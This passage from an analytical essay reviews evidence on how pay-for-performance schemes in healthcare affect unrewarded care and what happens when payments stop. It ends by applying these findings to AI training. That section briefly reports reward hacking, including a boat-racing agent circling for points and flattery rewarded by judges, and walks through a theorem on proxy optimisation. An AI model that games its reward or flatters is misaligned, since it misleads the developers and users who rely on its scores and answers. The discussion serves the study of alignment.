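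The argument that the benefit came from learning rests on how it was distributed. The benefit grew with the number of targeted patients a doctor treated, but each additional patient added less, as one would expect from practice. It did not spread to colleagues, and staff outside the teams directly involved often did not know about the scheme. The estimated benefit per targeted patient was somewhat larger for unpaid heart and lung conditions, which resemble the paid ones (0.010 points), than for other unpaid conditions (0.006), but the difference could be due to chance.

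Better staffing could explain the result almost as well as learning. Hospital executives had agreed to invest any bonus in the teams that earned it, and the scheme brought specialist nurses to work on the paid conditions. Doctors with many targeted patients may therefore have had better-staffed teams, which would help their other patients even if the doctors had learned nothing. Britteon and colleagues consider this possibility but prefer learning, because the benefit was no longer statistically significant when they measured a doctor's involvement by the share of patients who were targeted instead of the number. They argue that skill comes from the number of cases a doctor has handled, whatever else the doctor does.

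That argument may account for the benefit, but not for the change in the harm. With the share-based measure, the estimated harm for doctors with no involvement fell from 0.321 points to 0.093 and also lost significance. A doctor with no targeted patients has a value of zero on both the share and the number, so the same doctors are at this end of the scale under either measure. The estimate changes because it comes from a straight line that the team fitted through all the doctors, and the line depends on how they are spaced along the scale. The diversion of resources is therefore less certain than its significance in the main analysis suggests.

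The data also include only one year before the scheme. Death rates in the two parts of the country moved together during that year, but four quarters are too few to reveal a slow divergence. Because the scheme covered a single region, anything else that changed in north-west hospitals after 2008 could have affected the result. But the harm persisted when the team excluded neighbouring regions from the comparison, and when they excluded regions that had adopted similar incentives.

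Despite these doubts, the study shows how an average effect near zero can mislead. It could mean that nothing happened, or that some patients gained about as much in total as others lost.

### One treatment for two problems

A Taiwanese diabetes programme offers a narrower test, comparing two unpaid results for the same patients and doctors. The programme pays doctors for enrolling patients, for check-ups and for good results on blood sugar and LDL ("bad") cholesterol. Doctors whose patients score in the top quarter receive the equivalent of about $33 a patient, and there is a smaller bonus for improvement. The programme also pays doctors to measure triglycerides (a blood fat) and HDL ("good") cholesterol, but not for bringing either to a healthy level.

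*Examining the Long-term Spillover Effects of a Pay-for-Performance Program* (Chen, Chien and Cheng, 2023) followed 7,688 patients who enrolled in 2017 and compared them with 15,376 similar patients who had seen the same group of doctors but never enrolled. The table shows how much the odds of a healthy result changed for enrolled patients, relative to the others. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

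| Result | Paid for? | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | yes | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| LDL cholesterol | yes | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Triglycerides | no | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.05 (not significant) |
| HDL cholesterol | no | 1.04 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.97 (not significant) |

The improvement in triglycerides was small. If 80% of patients had healthy levels to begin with, an odds ratio of 1.11 would raise the figure to just under 82%.

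Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two unpaid results, triglycerides and HDL, to how doctors treat them. Metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, lowers both blood sugar and triglycerides. It does little for HDL, which responds better to exercise, diet and weight loss. A doctor who prescribes metformin to earn the blood sugar bonus therefore improves triglycerides without extra work, but improving HDL requires a separate effort.

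This is an unusually complete form of joint production, because the doctor needn't even think about the unpaid goal. The comparison is also a reasonable test of whether sharing a procedure matters, since the two unpaid results were otherwise so similar. But it covers only two results, and the team did not show that enrolled patients took more metformin. Doctors chose which patients to enrol, and may have chosen those most likely to improve. The laboratory results went back only to 2015, so the researchers could not use them to check that the groups had previously followed parallel trends. They used hospital admissions for diabetes instead.

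Using the same doctors for both groups can also bias the comparison. It overstates the benefit if doctors took time from the other patients, and understates it if they applied what they had learned to everyone.

### Rwanda's quality multiplier

Rwanda's scheme dealt with unrewarded care by making almost everything affect the payment a little. From 2006, the government paid health centres for 24 services, ranging from $0.09 for a woman's first prenatal visit to $4.59 for a birth at the centre and $8.93 for testing a child exposed to HIV. It then multiplied the total by a quality score between 0 and 1:

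bonus = quality score × sum of (payment per service × number of services)

District officials set the score through unannounced inspections, which covered supplies, staffing, record-keeping and whether staff followed clinical guidelines. For example, a centre that had earned $1,000 in payments for services and had a score of 0.7 would receive $700. If it raised its score to 0.8 by improving care that had no price of its own, it would receive another $100. A higher score was worth more to a centre that did more paid work.

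The government chose at random which districts would get the scheme first, but then redrew district boundaries and had to reassign several. *Multitasking and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Pay-for-Performance in Health Care* (Sherry, Bauhoff and Mohanan, 2016) compares 12 early districts with seven later ones, using household surveys from before and after the first districts began. The later districts received extra money equal to the average bonus, with no conditions attached, so the comparison separates the effect of the incentive from that of a bigger budget.

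The share of women giving birth in a health facility rose by 9.8 percentage points, from 30%. Among services with no payment of their own, the share of pregnant women given iron supplements rose by 9.3 points (from 30%), and the share who had a urine test rose by 5.1 points (from 9%). Five other parts of prenatal care and vitamin A for children showed no clear change, and nothing on the list fell significantly.

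Sherry and colleagues offer two explanations for the increase in unpaid services. Centres may have wanted a better quality score, or the services may have been easier to provide alongside paid prenatal care. The first seems more likely, because the paid parts of prenatal care did not clearly improve. Women were no more likely to complete four visits, so extra visits probably don't explain the extra iron and urine tests. If the quality score was responsible, Rwanda is evidence that a payer can protect unpriced services by rewarding them indirectly, but weaker evidence about services that affect no payment at all.

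The results also varied with the earlier quality of local care. In the middle third of areas, iron supplements rose by 14.2 points, blood pressure checks by 12.0 and urine tests by 7.0. In the weakest third, none of the unrewarded services improved. Sherry and colleagues suggest that the weakest centres may have lacked the staff and equipment to do more. Less money could also have contributed, because these centres may have earned below-average bonuses while weak centres in the comparison districts received the full average amount.

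### Two studies of the QOF

The two most important studies of care that the QOF never rewarded also seem to conflict. Sutton and colleagues found that unrewarded recording rose in Scotland, while Doran and colleagues found that unrewarded measurement in England had fallen below its earlier trend by the third year.

The Scottish and English studies differ partly in which patients they covered. The Scottish spillover estimates cover only patients with a condition the QOF targeted, who were therefore likely to come in anyway. The English study also covered conditions such as dementia and arthritis, and it excluded patients from an unpaid indicator if the QOF paid for the same task because of another illness they had.

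But this explains less than it seems to, because the Scottish team also excluded paid tasks from its unpaid count, and four of the nine unpaid measurements in the English study were for patients with heart disease or high blood pressure, who had paid checks too. The next table gives simple averages, in percentage points, of the third-year gaps from trend that Doran and colleagues report.

| Unpaid measurement | Patients with heart disease or high blood pressure | Other patient groups |
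|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | −5.3 (4 indicators) | −5.4 (3 indicators) |
| Weight or blood pressure | none in the study | +5.9 (2 indicators) |

Blood tests fell short by the same amount whether or not the patients belonged to a group with paid checks. The type of task seems to matter more. The positive figure comes almost entirely from weighing patients with arthritis, which is quick. The Scottish study's largest gains in unpaid care were also in quick tasks, such as recording patients' weight or drinking.

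The "other" groups also include many people who were coming in for paid care, because the English team excluded a patient only if the QOF paid for the specific task being measured. A woman with arthritis and high blood pressure stayed in the arthritis group because the practice wasn't paid to weigh her, even though it was paid to check her blood pressure. Some of the increase in weighing may therefore have happened during paid visits.

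The Scottish study's shorter follow-up explains only part of its disagreement with the English study. The Scottish estimate pools the first two years of payments, and the English study found no overall gain in unrewarded measurement in the first of those years. The two studies would therefore probably still differ if they covered the same period.

The remaining difference between the studies is their choice of comparison. Both include cholesterol tests for patients with high blood pressure but no heart disease. In England, the share of these patients with a test on record rose from 53.9% in 2002–03 to 71.4% in 2004–05. Doran and colleagues compared this rise with the indicator's earlier trend and found no clear departure from it. Sutton and colleagues instead used unpaid checks on untargeted patients, which they assumed would otherwise have risen at the same pace.

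The English figures show how much this assumption can matter. Over the same two years, thyroid testing for patients with dementia rose from 13.8% to 19.0%. Cholesterol testing rose by about 12 points more than that, which would tend to count as a spillover under the Scottish approach. But cholesterol testing had already been rising by almost 9 points a year before the QOF, compared with 3 points for thyroid testing. Unpaid care for targeted patients can therefore rise faster than unpaid care for other people while only matching its own earlier trend, or even falling below it, so the findings of both studies can be correct.

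### A hypothesis with four parts

These studies suggest that unrewarded care is more likely to gain when it shares patients or doctors with rewarded care, when the same procedure serves both, and when the provider has spare capacity. It is more likely to lose when it needs separate work from staff or equipment already at capacity. The balance may also change over time. Researchers have tested some of these factors more directly than others.

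| Part | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shared patient or doctor | Practice records in Scotland and England; deaths in north-west hospitals | Tested, but with uncertain comparisons |
| Shared procedure | Triglycerides and HDL in Taiwan | Tested directly once, on two results |
| Spare capacity | Harm to patients of uninvolved doctors in north-west hospitals; no gains in the weakest areas of Rwanda | Inferred |
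| Time elapsed | Different results in early and later years of several schemes | Inferred, with no consistent direction |

Capacity could explain why hospitals in the north-west seem to have done more harm to unrewarded care than British family doctors did. The QOF brought practices enough money to hire staff, whereas Advancing Quality offered hospitals little money and required a lot of extra recording and auditing. But hospitals differ from family practices in many other ways, and none of these studies varied capacity while keeping the incentive the same. A direct test would give some providers targets and extra staff, and others only the targets.

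How long a scheme has run is the weakest part of the explanation. Under the QOF, unrewarded measurement kept to its trend at first and later fell below it. In the north-west, the early evaluations pointed to harm and the later one to benefit, at least for two conditions. In Taiwan, an early benefit faded, though the third-year figure is close enough to the others that this could be chance. Time probably matters only through other changes, as doctors become more skilled, new staff fill their clinics, and practices feel the effects of systems they never set up. Some of these changes may help unrewarded care and others may harm it, so a scheme's age alone does not predict much.

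A hypothesis with this many parts can also explain almost any result after the fact. Someone can attribute a rise in unrewarded care to a procedure it shares with rewarded care, and a fall to staff being too busy. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide before seeing the results which unrewarded tasks share patients, procedures or equipment with rewarded ones.

The English QOF figures allow a rough version of such a test. Practices earned money for testing cholesterol in patients with heart disease, and could have checked blood sugar in the same blood sample. They earned nothing for any blood test in patients who only had high blood pressure. If sharing a procedure helps, blood sugar testing should have held up better in heart disease. The closest comparison, of blood sugar testing in the two groups, fits this hypothesis, with a shortfall of 5.0 points in heart disease and 9.9 in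 high blood pressure. The other two comparisons go against it, because cholesterol and kidney tests fell short by only 2.1 and 4.3 points in patients with high blood pressure, where there was no paid blood test to share either.

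## What happens when payment stops

Pay-for-performance schemes regularly drop indicators, and whole schemes sometimes close. The QOF dropped many indicators in 2014 and Scotland left it in 2016, which let researchers see whether doctors kept providing care that no longer earned payments. These changes could also test the displacement view, because if payments displaced some care that was never rewarded, that care should recover once the payments stop.

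### Three predictions

When payment stops, the care it rewarded could persist, return to its level before the payments began, or fall below that level. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) describes how each might happen. Care would persist if payment had made it routine, led practices to set up lasting systems, or persuaded doctors that the task mattered. It would return to its earlier level if practices had relied on the money to employ extra staff, or if doctors had done the extra work only because it paid. It would fall below that level if payment had weakened doctors' wish to do the work for its own sake, an effect called motivation crowding-out. For example, a doctor who used to check diabetic patients' feet because it might save a leg could come to see the check as a way of earning points, and lose interest when the points are withdrawn.

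If care persists after payment stops, a payer can keep moving the same budget to new targets without losing the old gains. If crowding-out is strong, a scheme that ends can leave patients worse off than if it had never begun.

The multitask model gives numerical examples of the last two predictions. With γ at 0.5, a payment of 0.4 raises effort on the paid task from 0.67 to 1.20. Effort in the model depends only on current conditions, so if the doctor still values each unit of care at v = 1 when payment ends, her effort returns to 0.67. If being paid has lowered v to 0.8 for both tasks, her effort falls to 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or 0.53. For the improvement to last, something else must have changed, such as a new recall system that makes the task easier.

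Care can also fall below its old level without crowding-out. Suppose the doctor cares about her patients as much as ever, so v stays at 1, but the payer moves the 0.4 payment to the other task. Effort on the formerly rewarded task then falls to 0.40, which is lower than in the crowding-out case.

### Indicators that held steady

Kontopantelis and colleagues provide the main British evidence that care holds up after payment stops. They used the records of 13.8 million patients at 644 practices to recalculate performance on eight indicators that the QOF had dropped, two in 2006 and six in 2011. In the last year of payment, 91.1% of patients taking lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, had a blood level on record. Six years later, 92.5% did. Of the six indicators dropped in 2011, five were close to their projected trends a year later. The sixth, cholesterol testing in patients with heart disease,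 was 1.2 percentage points below its trend.

But practices still had a financial reason to do most of these tests. When the QOF stopped paying practices to measure blood pressure in diabetic patients, it still paid them to control it, and a patient without a reading counted as uncontrolled. A practice that stopped measuring would have lost the payment for control. The same was true of lithium, cholesterol and blood sugar, so we can learn little about habit from these results.

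Flu vaccination for people with asthma is a better test. The QOF dropped it in 2006, after new research cast doubt on its value for these patients. By 2011/12, practices were not paid for vaccinating about two thirds of them, who were too young to qualify and had no other qualifying illness. Doctors had both a financial and a medical reason to stop, yet the vaccination rate stayed between 78% and 79% throughout. After adjustment for changes in the sample of practices, it was only 0.7 percentage points lower than in the last paid year. Joint production may explain this as well as habit does, because practices were already vaccinating other patients every autumn and including people with asthma took little extra work.

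Some American incentives also ended without a decline in performance. The US government rates private Medicare insurance plans from one to five stars and pays them more than $3 billion a year in bonuses based on the ratings. Reid, Kommareddi and colleagues (2021), in *Does Removing Financial Incentives Lead to Declines in Performance?*, studied measures that the government had removed from the ratings, so that they no longer affected bonuses or appeared on the website where people compare plans. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* lists this study among those that found no decline. But the bonuses went to insurers, long after the care took place, so many doctors may not have noticed the incentive or its removal.

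At US veterans' hospitals, improvements in care for heart failure, pneumonia and acute coronary disease lasted up to three years after incentives ended, according to a summary in *Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care* (El-Shal, Cubi-Molla and Jofre-Bonet, 2022). The incentives came with a wider improvement programme, so the lasting gains may have come from that programme rather than the payments. A trial in five countries separated the effects of payment and support. It gave some practices 12 weeks of payments for screening patients for heavy drinking, and some practices training and support. Nine months on, only the benefit of the training had lasted.

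### Larger falls in England after 2014

*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) tracks 12 of the indicators that the QOF dropped in 2014, and six that it still paid for, at 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. All 12 dropped indicators fell in the first year, while the other six barely moved. *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* (Isles, 2018), the university's account of the research, adds results for the third year. Both sources give figures for three of the indicators, in percentage points.

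| Dropped indicator | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure | −62.3 | −71.6 |
| Thyroid test for patients with an underactive thyroid | −12.1 | −9.2 |
| Controlled cholesterol in patients with heart disease | −10.7 | −10.1 |

Recording of whether patients smoked fell the least in the first year, by 5.8 points. By the third year, recorded pregnancy advice for women with epilepsy had fallen by 65.9 points, and the share of epilepsy patients recorded as seizure-free had fallen by 53.6 points.

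The fall probably reflects less recording, since nobody believes that half of these patients began having seizures because their doctors had lost a payment. A doctors' representative made this point when Pulse reported the findings, and said that a decline in recording was expected. He also argued that some of the lost tests, such as cholesterol tests for diabetic patients who were already treated and well controlled, had never been worth doing every year, in which case part of the fall was an improvement.

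Coding can't explain the whole decline, because laboratory testing also fell. The share of eligible patients who had thyroid tests fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of people with serious mental illness who had blood sugar tests was down by 37.5 points after three years. Those blood sugar tests are hard to dismiss as unnecessary, because people with serious mental illness die around 20 years earlier than the general population, mostly from preventable causes.

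For this group, researchers could also see what happened when payment resumed. Matias, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* that 66% of patients with serious mental illness had their body mass index checked in 2013–14, the last year of payment. The rate fell to 50% a year later and 48% the year after that, and it stayed there until payment resumed in 2019–20, when it rose to 57%. Using blood pressure checks, which practices were paid for throughout, as the comparison, the team estimated that ending payment lowered body mass index checks by 14.3 percentage points within two years and that restoring it raised them by 10.2 points within one.

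Cholesterol checks, which need a laboratory, fell by less (6.8 points). Some of the change in weighing may therefore have been a change in what staff recorded rather than in how often they weighed patients. Still, the rates fell and recovered quickly, which suggests that payment had kept the checks frequent and that several years of payment had not made them routine.

### Scotland after it left the QOF

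The NHS often drops an indicator because scores have levelled off or because the task seems less important than others, so dropped indicators are an unusual group. Scotland instead removed every payment at once, to reduce bureaucracy and free doctors' time. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* compares 16 indicators there with the same indicators in England, which kept paying for them. The table shows some of the estimated effects in percentage points.

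| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | −31.0 | −40.2 |
| Foot check in diabetes | −13.8 | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure control in peripheral arterial disease | −12.5 | −18.5 |
| Blood pressure control in patients with high blood pressure | −10.5 | −13.7 |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes (loosest of three targets) | −3.2 | −5.0 |
| Flu vaccination in diabetes | −3.3 (not significant) | −2.4 (not significant) |
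| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | −0.8 (not significant) | −1.4 (not significant) |

Twelve of the 16 indicators had fallen significantly one year after payment stopped, and ten had fallen significantly after three years. The share of patients with serious mental illness who had a care plan on record fell from 64.9% in 2013–14 to 24.3% in 2018–19.

The falls were largest for tasks that staff confirm by ticking a box. They were smaller for blood pressure, which a doctor can note in free text that the software doesn't count, and smallest for prescriptions and laboratory results. The research team therefore concluded that the care itself had probably become slightly worse, but by much less than the largest recorded falls.

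The treatments whose rates held up after payment stopped are weak evidence that doctors kept providing them out of habit. A repeat prescription continues until someone cancels it, so keeping a patient on aspirin takes little effort. All four estimates for flu vaccination were negative, and each one's margin of error includes a 7-point loss. Kontopantelis and colleagues mention a separate UK scheme that paid practices for vaccinating anyone aged 65 or over. If that scheme was still running in Scotland after 2016, practices were still being paid for many of these vaccinations.

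A smaller withdrawal in east London shows how much the method of counting can matter. The local NHS in Tower Hamlets let practices leave the QOF without losing money if they joined a scheme with fewer targets and more emphasis on the whole patient. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found that 29 of the 36 practices left and that their recorded scores dropped slightly within a year. Scores also dropped on all five examined indicators that the new scheme still paid for, so the loss of payment can't be the only cause. The team suggests that practices were still adjusting their administration.

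The widest gap was in reviews for patients newly diagnosed with cancer. Practices that had left the QOF scored 80%, and those that had stayed scored 97%. Those scores leave out patients whom the practices had excluded, and the practices that stayed had excluded more. When Tzortziou Brown and colleagues counted every patient, the figures were 63% and 62%.

### Falls below the starting level

Only a fall below the level before payment would distinguish crowding-out from a simple return to that level. The best-known example comes from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian organisation that both insures and treats its patients. Lester, Schmittdiel and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators*, studied 35 of its medical facilities. From 1999 to 2003, the facilities earned money for screening diabetic patients for eye damage, and the screening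 rate rose from 84.9% to 88.1%. After four years without payment, it had fallen to 80.5%. Cervical screening rose from 77.4% to 78.0% over two paid years, then fell to 74.3% over five unpaid ones. It began to rise again when payment returned in 2006.

Eye and cervical screening rates both ended up lower than at the start, as crowding-out predicts. But Kaiser had moved the money to other indicators, keeping the total a facility could earn about the same. In the multitask model, that alone can reduce effort on a task below its original level. Kaiser also stopped sending out lists of patients due for eye screening but kept the reminders for cervical screening, which may partly explain why eye screening fell by about 3.1 percentage points a year and cervical screening by only 1.6.

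The bonuses went to facilities and did not affect doctors' pay, so it is also unclear why the doctors' own motivation would have suffered. The earliest figures come from years when payment was already in place, so the rates before payment are unknown.

Alcohol screening in England fits the crowding-out prediction more closely. *Impact of the introduction and withdrawal of financial incentives* (O'Donnell, Angus and Hanratty, 2019) compared screening before, during and after a payment that ran from April 2008 to March 2015. According to the Scottish study's summary, screening did not improve when payment began, but fell below its 2008 level soon after payment ended.

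The multitask model can reproduce this odd pattern. Suppose the payment is only 0.1 and it lowers v from 1 to 0.8. Effort on the paid task is then

(0.1 + 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

which is exactly what it was before payment. The money has replaced the lost motivation, so nothing seems to have happened. When the money stops, effort falls to 0.53. A payment could therefore look useless while it lasted and still do harm by ending.

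Other explanations fit the alcohol figures too. Practices may have kept asking about drinking without coding the answers, and the QOF was still paying them for other work. Neither O'Donnell's study nor Kaiser's records measured motivation. El-Shal and colleagues cite a study in the Democratic Republic of Congo which found that health workers who had lost performance pay were less motivated than workers who had never received it. That is the right comparison for crowding-out, but losing income is discouraging even if it doesn't change a person's reasons for treating patients.

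### Comparing the gains with the losses

Ho and colleagues compared the effects of starting and ending QOF payments. Eleven of their 30 studies had enough data for this comparison. The table gives the median difference from the projected trend, in percentage points.

| Indicators | Payment begins, year 1 | Payment begins, year 3 | Payment ends, year 1 | Payment ends, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
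| All | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple processes | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex processes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Paired indicators | +3.8 | +1.4 | −3.9 | −3.9 |

A year after payment began, 74 of 83 indicators were above their earlier trends, but by the third year only 40 of 72 were. All the figures for the end of payment come from 31 indicators.

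If the top row is taken literally, practices gained 0.7 points from the QOF and lost 12.8 when it ended, which would leave patients much worse off than if the scheme had never existed. Ho and colleagues suggest that payment may have reduced doctors' own motivation to maintain quality. Their figures are consistent with this but do not prove it.

The gains and losses are hard to compare because they mostly belong to different indicators. Some of the largest losses were in items with no matching figure for the gain, such as pregnancy advice for women with epilepsy. The paired indicators in the bottom row avoid most of this problem because they cover 14 kinds of care with data on both the gain and the loss. Their losses are far smaller, and in the first year the median loss almost equaled the median gain, as it would if care had returned to its old level. The pairs are still imperfect, since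 some match a blood pressure target of 145/85 with targets of 150/90 and 140/80.

The comparison with earlier trends also uses different baselines for the start and end of payment, because care was improving when payment began and was stable when it ended. Suppose that 50%, 55% and 60% of patients get a certain check in the three years before payment. Payment immediately lifts the rate to 71%, and it rises slowly to 75% by the third year. The old trend would also have reached 75% by then, so the estimated effect of payment is zero. The rate stays at 75% until payment ends and then drops to 65%, so the estimated effect of ending payment is a loss of 10 points. These estimates suggest that the scheme achieved nothing and that ending it did harm, even though 65% of patients now get the check, compared with 60% just before the scheme started.

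Nobody observed whether the rate would have kept climbing without payment, so it is unclear whether patients in this example lost anything. Missing readings add to the uncertainty because they make blood pressure control appear to get worse.

A real fall in care below its level before payment began could have causes other than reduced motivation. In England, the QOF kept paying for other indicators, and practices may have moved their effort to those. A convincing test of crowding-out would track the same kind of care from before payment began until well after it stopped, in a scheme that ended completely, using a measure that does not depend on what staff choose to code.

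### Does never-rewarded care recover?

Almost all of this research tracks care that was formerly rewarded. All 31 indicators in the review by Ho and colleagues had once earned money, and the team that studied Scotland had data only on formerly rewarded care. Measuring never-rewarded care after payment ends would directly test whether payment had displaced it. In the two-task model with γ at 0.5, removing a payment of 0.4 raises effort on the never-rewarded task by 0.27 units. The rise is the same whether v is 1 or 0.8, so crowding-out during the scheme would not mask it. Effort on that task instead falls by 0.27 if the tasks help each other and γ is −0.5, and it does not change if spillovers are negligible.

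Most schemes drop some indicators and keep others, so adding a third task makes the model more realistic. In the table below, each pair of tasks competes (γ = 0.5), v is 1, and each payment is 0.4.

| Stage | Task that loses payment | Task that keeps payment | Never-rewarded task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two tasks paid | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One payment ends | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
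| Both payments end | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When one payment ends, some of the freed effort goes to tasks that are still paid and some to tasks that never were. Minchin and colleagues found that the six indicators that kept their payments in 2014 hardly changed, which is some evidence against strong competition between tasks. But these indicators may have had little room to rise, and if much of what practices gave up was ticking boxes, they did not free much time.

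A team based mainly in Manchester, including Sutton, Meacock and Kristensen, planned to examine never-rewarded care as well. Its proposal is registered with the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which supplies researchers with anonymised records from British practices. The QOF dropped 40 of its 121 indicators in 2014, and the team wanted to know whether doctors had shifted their efforts towards the patients and tasks that still earned money. The proposal divides care into tasks that lost payment, tasks that kept it, and tasks that national guidelines recommend but the QOF had never paid for. It covers seven conditions, including diabetes and stroke, and seven tasks, including recording weight and giving flu jabs. The researchers do not appear to have published any results. Another proposal registered with CPRD, intended to inform NHS England's review of the QOF, covers only formerly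 rewarded care.

The closest published test comes from Egypt. From 2001, clinics in a reform programme could earn bonuses for meeting targets on 11 indicators, including prenatal visits and vaccinations. These bonuses could reach 275% of a staff member's basic salary. The government ended them everywhere in September 2008 because the funds that paid for them were running out. El-Shal and colleagues used household surveys to compare the areas around these clinics with areas around clinics that had never joined the programme.

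By 2014, the share of pregnant women receiving iron supplements had fallen by 9.4 percentage points relative to the comparison areas. Knowledge of contraceptive methods had fallen by 11.3 points, and the death rate among children under five had risen by 2.7 points. The bonuses had not directly rewarded any of these outcomes, and the outcomes they had rewarded did not change significantly.

This is the opposite of the recovery that displacement predicts. It doesn't fit joint production well either, because then the formerly rewarded care should have fallen too, and by more. A likely reason is that the government replaced the bonuses with a per-case payment based on the number of outpatient visits. That would encourage clinics to keep up the number of prenatal visits but shorten each one, leaving less time for iron tablets and advice about contraception. If so, the new payment may have displaced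 unrewarded care. The study has only one survey after the change, taken six years later, so it can't show when the decline began.

One study could not establish whether leaving the QOF reversed a side effect of the scheme in Scotland. From 2006 the QOF paid practices for giving anti-clotting drugs to patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Recording an untreated patient's condition as "resolved" removed that patient from the calculation and raised the practice's score. Quinn, Hosier and colleagues (2022), in *An interrupted time-series analysis of the effects of withdrawal of financial incentives*, estimate that such records in Scotland rose by 0.79 a month per 1,000 patients with the condition when payment began and fell by 0.39 when it ended. The 95% confidence interval for the second estimate runs from a fall of 3.21 to a rise of 2.42,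 so the study could not have detected even a complete reversal.

Researchers could use the same kind of data to look for displacement. Quinn and colleagues had records from practices in Scotland and England up to September 2019, more than three years after Scotland left the QOF. Researchers could compare how often doctors in the two countries ordered tests that national guidelines recommend but the QOF never paid for, before and after 2016. A relative rise in Scotland would support displacement, and a relative fall would support joint production. Any recovery might be slow, since the original shortfall in England took three years to appear. Doctors may also have spent the time they gained on longer conversations with patients, which have no code and so would not appear in the records.

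## Whether findings about clinicians apply to AI training

The argument for applying research on doctors to AI has three premises.

1. Payment schemes and training runs both reward a partial metric.
2. Doctors and AI models both respond to the reward.
3. Unmeasured behaviour shares some of its inputs with measured behaviour.

If all three are true, a reward will also change unmeasured behaviour, and the metric won't show in which direction. The change may be small and may not be harmful. A developer who accepts this has a reason to check unmeasured behaviour, but no reason to expect a loss as large as the one Doran and colleagues found under the QOF.

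### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Contracts between people rarely cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the reward functions used to train AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. The people who write contracts or reward functions can't foresee everything, and adding detail takes work. A reward also can't include a quality that nobody knows how to score, much as a contract can't usefully include a promise that no court could verify. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

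They then apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to a self-driving car. A designer can reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is hard. A strong reward for arriving quickly could make the car less cooperative, so a weaker one may work better, just as a payer may do better to pay less for measured care.

AI rewards can cover more of what matters than QOF points do, because a person who compares two answers can judge each as a whole. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, object that an overall score reduces many qualities to one number and so loses most of the information. But their own model also treats what the designer wants as a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities, and a score that matched it would lose nothing important. Their example of flattery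 is more persuasive. Judges who can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one will reward the pleasing one. Testing also gets harder as models use more tools, since 10 tools make 45 pairs that could interact badly and 20 tools make 190. AI rewards therefore still leave out some of what matters.

Doctors have a safeguard against neglecting unrewarded work that a reward function lacks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes and knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase, because law, custom and conscience cover what the contract leaves out. In the multitask model, v, the value a doctor places on care for its own sake, has the same effect. A language model has learned much about such norms from human writing, but training on a score could still teach it to ignore them.

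### The conditions for unlimited harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that optimising a partial metric for long enough can do unlimited harm. Its model describes the state of the world, s, by L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility, U(s), is continuous and strictly increases with each attribute. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increases with each attribute, so increasing one attribute leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ. An AI system maximises a proxy, a continuous score that strictly increases with each of J < L attributes and ignores the rest.

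They call optimisation "u-costly" if pushing the proxy to its highest possible value, or upwards forever if it has none, must bring utility down to u or lower in the long run. Their main theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u, ignoring the minimums, is compact. This means that the set includes its edges and that no attribute can rise or fall without limit inside it.
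- For every u, every such proxy and every attribute k that the proxy ignores, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ is below B.

Suppose an answer has two attributes, accuracy (x), which the developer measures, and clarity (y), which the developer does not. The two share a fixed budget, x + y ≤ 4, and

U = 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

Each extra unit of either attribute is then worth half as much as the one before. Zero is an ordinary level, and negative clarity means the answer confuses the reader.

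| Accuracy (measured) | Clarity (unmeasured) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

Training on accuracy alone moves the answer down the table, which raises utility at first and then lowers it. How far utility falls depends on how low clarity can go. Utility never drops below 0.94 if the minimum clarity is 0, but it ends at −14 if the minimum is −4. The theorem's B is a minimum low enough to guarantee that utility ends at or below a chosen level. If that level is zero, a minimum clarity of −1 is low enough.

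The harm also depends on diminishing returns. If utility were simply x + y, it could stay at 4 however much clarity was traded for accuracy. The first condition would then fail, because the set of good states would be unbounded and therefore not compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions that guarantee compactness. U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. As an attribute grows, the extra utility per unit of extra resources must never rise and must approach zero. The resources used by each extra unit of the attribute must also stay above some fixed positive amount. The original example meets all of these conditions.

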